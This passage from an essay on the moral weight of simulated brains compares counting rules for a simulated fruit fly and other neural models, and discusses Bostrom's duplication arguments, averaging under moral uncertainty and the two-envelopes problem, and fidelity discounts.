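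Tomasik describes the opposite reading, in which sliding in the insulation makes no moral difference, so each half must be worth half as much as the original and value is proportional to physical size. Tomasik is inclined to side with Bostrom. He points out that one stubbed toe isn't an astronomical disaster just because we could in principle rearrange the matter of the universe into vast numbers of tiny creatures stubbing their toes.

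### Duplicated parts and unreliable parts

Bostrom next considers duplicating only part of a computer. Suppose an engineer replaces each logic gate with two identical gates side by side, whose outputs join before reaching the next pair. The computer now has twice as many gates but still only one stream of experience, because neither set of gates can run the program independently of the other, and a single gate is too simple to have experiences.

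The engineer could then let the paths run separately for two gates before they join, then for 200, then for a large part of the computer. Bostrom's test is whether the added part would have produced an experience if it had existed alone. Once the added part is large enough and stays separate for long enough, it duplicates a fragment of the experience, and when it includes the whole computer, it duplicates the whole experience.

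By this standard, two complete copies of Eon Systems' fly would count twice, but the duplicate visual neurons within it don't add a second fly, because neither set could run the rest of the brain alone. At most, they might duplicate some visual experience, if a model of the fly's motion vision could have any by itself.

Bostrom reaches a stranger conclusion by considering unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Suppose each gate in a computer has an inherent 99% chance of giving the right output. A run of 1,000 gate operations would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, but suppose a much longer run is entirely correct by luck. The same sequence would have produced an experience if the gates were perfectly reliable, but would have been a coincidence that merely looked like the program running if their outputs were random.

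Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. He also doesn't think it would become dimmer or lose parts, since unreliability affects every part of the program equally. He concludes that the amount of experience falls gradually while its quality stays the same, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience. A pain that fell from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

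One could instead say that there is no definite answer to whether such a computer runs the program. Bostrom replies that we could make our ordinary concept of a mind more precise by allowing fractional numbers of minds. That would help someone who wants numerical weights, but it doesn't provide a formula for converting 99% reliability into a fraction.

Modern servers make so few errors that the discount for a simulated fly would be negligible. Synapses in the fly model work every time, whereas Carlsmith cites evidence that an arriving spike has anywhere from less than a 10% chance to more than a 90% chance of making a biological release site discharge its transmitter. These failures count as errors only if the brain's "program" requires every synapse to be reliable, in which case a simulation could contain more experience than the animal it copies. If the program includes the randomness,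 a synapse that responds to 30% of spikes may be working perfectly.

### One fly on 1,000 servers, or 1,000 flies on one

Suppose a laboratory runs a copy of the point-neuron fly on each of 1,000 servers, which receive the same input and vote on the result so that a fault in one can't affect the outcome. Together the servers perform about 14 trillion operations per second, which is above the low end of Carlsmith's range for a human brain. Counting operations could therefore give them the weight of a person.

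On Bostrom's argument, the answer depends on how the servers vote. If they compare every voltage after each 0.1-millisecond step and overwrite any that disagree with the majority, no server can diverge from the others. This arrangement resembles the computer with duplicated gates and should have the weight of one fly, 1.6 millionths of a human's. If each server runs a whole simulation and they vote only on the fly's final movements, a server whose input changed would carry on independently, so there would be 1,000 flies with a total weight of 1,600 millionths. If they vote every second, the weight would fall somewhere in between, because the servers could differ until the next vote corrected them.

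Now suppose the laboratory simulates 1,000 flies in one batch on a single processor. They share a program and one table of connections, but each has its own voltages and input, and a spike in one fly never affects another. By Bostrom's test, these are still 1,000 flies. They would remain 1,000 even if they all received the same input, because changing one fly's input would change only that fly. But if the software detected that the inputs matched, calculated one fly and copied the answer 999 times, only one simulation would be running.

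Paul Almond, whom Tomasik quotes, gives redundancy more weight. He thinks that the thickness of a computer's wires affects the value of a mind running on it, and that "the greater the degree of redundancy in the substrate, the greater the value". On this view, the 1,000 voting servers matter more than one server, even if they correct each other at every step. This has some appeal, because 999 of them could fail and the fly simulation would still run. It also avoids a sudden jump in value when someone slides insulation into a wire.

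But Almond's view brings back much of the inefficiency objection. A laboratory could increase a fly's moral weight by buying thicker cables or keeping spare servers running, without changing the fly's behavior or adding a second fly that could respond differently. Bostrom's test seems better suited to assigning weights, since it requires a complete simulation that could respond differently from the others. The total weight would then be the number of such simulations multiplied by the weight of each.

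## Stating a weight when the counts disagree

A simulation's weight can differ depending on whether it is based on neurons, units, synapses or computation, but someone deciding how much to spend on the simulation's welfare still needs a figure. Shriver advised combining neuron counts with other kinds of evidence. Anyone weighing a simulation also has to work out how to combine the different counts with one another.

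### Five simulations side by side

The table compares five simulations with a living fly's brain. Numbers in brackets are fractions of the fly's total. The columns for model units and state variables give only counts, because a living fly has neither.

| Simulation | Represented neurons | Model units | Synapses or connections | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living fly's brain | 139,255 (1) | None | 54.5 million synapses (1) | None |
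| Point-neuron fly | 127,400 (0.91) | 127,400 | About 50 million synapses (0.9) | 254,800 |
| Detailed worm circuit | 136 worm neurons (0.0010) | Unknown: 136 × compartments per cell | Unknown | Unknown: at least one per compartment |
| 512-group fly | 9,541 to 13,718 (0.07 to 0.10) | 1,512 | At least 25,000 links | 512 rates, plus connection strengths that can change |
| Walking circuit | 148 (0.0011) | 148 | Unknown: at most 21,756 connections | 148 |
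| Worm-brained fly | No fly neurons, 302 worm neurons (0.0022) | 302, plus the decoder's | 6,700 to 10,000 synapses (0.0001 to 0.0002), plus the decoder's connections | At least 302 |

The neuron count of BAAIWorm, the detailed worm circuit, does not determine how many compartments or synapses it has. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* describes a different multicompartment model with all 302 of the worm's neurons and 6,702 synapses. BAAIWorm has fewer than half as many neurons, so it probably has fewer synapses. The figure for the walking circuit is an upper limit, because its 148 neurons can form at most 148 × 147 connections with one another.

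Even the fly's value of 1 depends on counting only the brain, which is all the map covers. Dorkenwald and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably insist on including the nerve cord. Only one of the walking circuit's 148 neurons, DNg100, has its cell body in the brain. Dividing by the roughly 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord together lowers the circuit's share from 0.0011 to 0.0009. Every other share in that column falls by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

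The order changes between columns. The walking circuit represents slightly more neurons than the worm circuit, but the worm circuit has more units if its cells have two compartments each. With 12 compartments per cell, it would have more units than the 512-group fly, and with 937, more than the point-neuron fly. A count that high is plausible, because Linssen and Koene note that software typically divides a reconstructed cell into thousands of compartments. The worm-brained fly ranks third by represented neurons if worm neurons count, and last if only fly neurons do.

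Counting state variables also changes the gaps between the simulations. The point-neuron fly has 84 times as many units as the 512-group fly, but about 500 times as many state variables if we count only the group rates for the smaller model. This is because Park's program recalculates the activity of the 1,000 Kenyon cells from the group rates at every step, so it doesn't need to store that activity. It does need to store the strengths of the connections that change when the fly learns. Each group that receives these connections can add up to 1,000 state variables, so a dozen such groups could bring the total to over 12,000.

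The walking circuit has 148 firing rates, one per neuron. The software that Mahdavi and colleagues used still holds all 4,604 neurons of the full network and clamps the deleted ones to zero, so removing neurons doesn't make it run any faster. Counting the state variables in memory would put the circuit well ahead of Park's 512 rates. But the clamped rates do nothing, so 148 is the better count.

### Averaging over the rules

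One way to handle the disagreement is to give each counting rule a probability and take the average:

average weight = Σ *p*_i · *w*_i

Here *w*_i is the simulation's weight under rule *i*, assuming it is sentient, and *p*_i is the probability that rule *i* is correct.

Suppose three rules for weighting the 512-group fly are equally likely. Counting represented neurons gives up to 0.099 of a fly, counting units gives 0.011, and dividing the model's 25,000 links by the 15 million connections in a fly's brain gives 0.0017. The average is 0.037 of a fly, and 89% of it comes from the first rule. If that rule had a probability of 10% and the other two had 45% each, it would still supply 64% of the average.

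The rule that gives the largest count can dominate the average even if hardly anyone believes it. Suppose each of BAAIWorm's cells had 1,000 compartments, and someone was 99% sure that only cells count and gave the remaining 1% to counting compartments. Their average weight for the simulation would be 0.011 of a fly, with 91% of that coming from the compartment rule. Doubling the number of compartments would nearly double the average.

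Brian Tomasik considers more extreme rules in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. If weight rose exponentially with the number of neurons, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than anyone else, or about 8,600 extra cells, would outweigh all other humans combined. Giving such a rule even a tiny probability would leave the other rules with almost no influence.

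Averages are supposed to take large possibilities into account, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a single average doesn't show which rule produced it. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* encourages people to list the results under each credible theory in a table, so that they don't keep the high cases and forget the low ones.

### Half a fly, or a five-hundredth of one

A worse problem appears when someone calculates the average in the other direction. Suppose that two equally likely rules value a simulation at 1 fly and at 0.001 of a fly. On average, the simulation is worth

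0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005 flies

By the same two rules, a fly is worth either 1 simulation or 1,000, which averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5 simulations

So a fly is worth about two simulations if one counts in flies, but about 500 if one counts in simulations. Someone who could help either one fly or 100 of these simulations would choose the simulations if they counted in flies (50 flies against 1), and the fly if they counted in simulations (500 simulations against 100).

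This is a moral version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and a player picks one at random. The other envelope holds either half or double the player's amount, so its expected value seems to be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 times that amount. The player should apparently switch, and then switch back for the same reason.

Ackermans (2025) attributes one version of the argument to the player overlooking a change in the unit of measurement. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, "the player's amount" is $10 when switching gains $10 and $20 when switching loses $10, so switching gains nothing on average. "One simulation" varies in the same way, since it is worth a whole fly under one rule and a thousandth of a fly under the other.

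A geometric mean would give consistent answers whether the weight is stated in flies or in simulations. The square root of 1 × 0.001 is about 0.032, so a simulation would be worth 0.032 flies and a fly about 32 simulations. But if even one rule gave a weight of zero, the mean would be zero, and someone who wants to maximise expected welfare needs an ordinary average.

### Fixing the unit on a known case

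In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik argues that the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is about facts, but not if it is about values. Suppose someone cares only about pleasure and measures it by how many neurons fire per second in certain parts of the brain. If they have studied humans but not elephants, they can set the human at 1 and average over the possible figures for elephants.

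The case is different when one moral theory values animals equally and another values them by brain size. Tomasik imagines a choice between one human and two elephants, each with a quarter of a human's neurons. With equal confidence in both theories, the expected value is 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human, so the elephants are favored. Multiplying every value in the brain-size theory by 1,000 doesn't change what that theory recommends, but the expected value becomes 251 for the elephants and 500.5 for the human, so the human is favored instead. No fact shows which scale is right. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each theory has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to divide resources.

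*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) defends the average weights that Rethink Priorities calculated for farmed animals. The averages set human welfare at 1, and not being a welfare subject at 0, under every theory. The theories disagree about how well brain size or behavior indicates what an animal feels. A pricked finger feels the same to a human whichever theory is true, so the human unit stays fixed while the animal's weight varies.

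Similarly, St Jules (2024) argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* that discovering humans have 86 billion neurons, not 100 billion, wouldn't change how much anyone's pain seems to matter. St Jules would not use an animal or an artificial system as the unit for moral weights, partly because it might have no welfare. If a simulation's weight could be zero, expressing a fly's value in simulations would involve dividing by zero, making the average infinite or undefined.

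In the comments on Shiller's post, a reader, titotal, objects with a case about neuron counts. A human and an alien can save only one of two crewmates, a human or an alien, and only the number of neurons matters. The human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. On average, the alien is worth 3.025 humans. By the same reasoning, the alien concludes that the human is worth 3.025 aliens, so each wants to save the crewmate of the other species. Since the situation is symmetrical, titotal thinks the reasoning must be wrong.

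Shiller replies that the situation isn't symmetrical, because each of them knows directly what their own experience is like but not the other's. This is a reasonable defence of averaging over theories of how much animals feel. It works less well when weight depends on neuron count alone, as titotal stipulates, because introspection gives people very little idea of how many neurons they have.

For simulations, using human units at least prevents the mistake of averaging in fly units, which is easy to make with a table in which the fly is 1. Nobody knows what a fly's experiences are like, and its weight also depends on the counting rule. It is 1.6 millionths of a human's by neurons but 0.055 millionths by synapses. Suppose a simulation is worth a whole fly by neurons and 0.001 of a fly by synapses. In human units, the simulation averages 0.80 millionths and the fly 0.83 millionths, so the simulation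 is worth 97% of a fly. If the two values were swapped, the simulation would average 0.028 millionths, or 3% of a fly. The earlier answer of half a fly is right only if both rules give the fly the same weight.

A fixed unit makes the arithmetic consistent but doesn't supply good probabilities. Shiller warns against simply extending the Rethink Priorities method to non-biological systems, and thinks behavior such as play may be weaker evidence in fruit flies than in chickens. The human unit also doesn't settle disagreements about values. Someone who thinks brain size matters in itself, regardless of how things feel, would do better to list the results separately or use something like Tomasik's parliament.

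Other people may be certain that they care about both a brain's size and its being a whole organism. Tomasik considers giving a brain of size *s* the value *f*(*s*) + *w*, where *f*(*s*) depends on size and *w* is a fixed amount for each whole organism. A simulated fly with few units would then keep some weight for acting as one animal. Tomasik doubts this formula because it could give an insect and a bacterium nearly equal value. The two-envelopes problem also returns if someone is unsure how large *w* should be.

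### Discounts for missing biological detail

A neuron count doesn't reflect how well each simulated neuron imitates its biological counterpart. One could correct for this by multiplying the weight by a fidelity score, so that a simulation that was 80% faithful would get 80% of the weight.

Linssen and Koene describe how one might measure the fidelity of an emulated human brain, meaning how closely its characteristics correspond to those of the person whose brain was scanned. One set of tests would compare the network's activity with the brain's, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes and correlations between cells. Another would compare skills such as planning, language and movement, along with memories of the person's life. The aim is to match the person rather than to score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have trouble reading.

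No standard set of tests exists for judging an emulation's fidelity, and it is unclear what scores would be good enough. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They add that there is no agreement on which mental capacities give an emulation moral status, so tests for those capacities would be a separate task.

Fidelity can also be a poor measure of an emulation's welfare. Linssen and Koene point out that missing synapses in a brain map could erase or distort memories. The emulation would be less like the original person, but a burn might hurt it just as much. They also warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders. A fidelity discount would give the resulting suffering less weight because the copy was poor. Conversely, an emulation that lacked only the capacity for pain might be discounted very little.

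The score also depends heavily on what the tests cover. Mahdavi and colleagues score the walking circuit in two ways. The first is loss of rhythm, which averages 0.017 and might be read as 98% faithfulness. The second is a broader measure that also covers the frequency, size and timing of the movements and which motor neurons are active. The circuit is 0.41 away from the full network on this measure, while the interface neurons alone are 2.95 away. Some broken circuits score above 8, so the broader measure can't be read as a percentage. Adding a fourth interneuron reduces the worst loss of rhythm in 32 trials from 0.33 to 0.004, but improves the broader measure only from 0.41 to 0.37.

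Published scores can sound more general than they are. Andregg (2026) announced Eon Systems' simulation in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' predictions, which they tested without a virtual body.

Some missing details seem relevant to welfare, such as hunger and the ability to learn from punishment. *Connectomes* argues that without dendrites and differences in excitability, point-neuron models can make predictions about populations but not single cells. That is another reason to treat the point-neuron fly's 127,400 neurons as an upper limit. Naming gaps like these and extending the range downwards seems more informative than combining them with unrelated errors in one percentage.

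### Discounting twice

A weight usually enters a decision together with the probability that the simulation is sentient:

expected weight = (probability of sentience) × (weight if sentient)

Missing biological detail could lower either the probability of sentience or the neuron count, so it is easy to count the same doubt twice. Suppose someone would give the point-neuron fly a 10% chance of sentience if its units were perfect copies of neurons, but thinks the missing dendrites and chemistry should halve its expected weight. They could do this by lowering the probability to 5% or by counting each unit as half a neuron. Doing both would cut the weight to a quarter.

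To avoid counting the missing detail twice, one can assume the simulation is sentient and ask whether that detail still makes its welfare count for less. If the only worry was that point neurons might produce no experience at all, it doesn't, and the weight should stay as it was. If the simulation also seems likely to have a narrower range of feelings, that is a separate reason to lower the weight.

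The same applies to integrated information theory, which implies that ordinary software has no experiences. That implication belongs in the probability of sentience, and someone who also enters the theory as a counting rule with a weight of zero counts the same implication twice.

### What to report with a weight

Mahdavi and colleagues insist that a finding about which neurons are sufficient belongs to a particular combination of model, parameters, task, method of removal and error measures, and not to a brain as such. A weight for a simulation likewise means little without an account of how someone arrived at it. The account should include:

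- The model and its version, including the version of the connectome.
- What each unit stands for: a cell, part of a cell, a group of cells or nothing in an animal. If it stands for a group, the report should give the size of the group and say where that number came from.
- What the count excludes, such as glia, duplicate units, deleted neurons that the software still stores, trained decoders and the nerve cord.
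- The counting rule and the reference being. The two counts should be of the same kind.
- The lowest and highest weights under the rules that the person takes seriously, with any average shown separately along with its probabilities and unit.

The entry for Park's fly could say that the model has 512 groups and 1,000 Kenyon cells from version 783 of the fly connectome, without the optic lobes or nerve cord. Counting units gives 0.018 millionths of a human's weight, and counting represented neurons gives up to 0.16 millionths before evolution changes the group sizes. Both figures assume that the simulation is sentient, and the entry should give the probability of that on a separate line.
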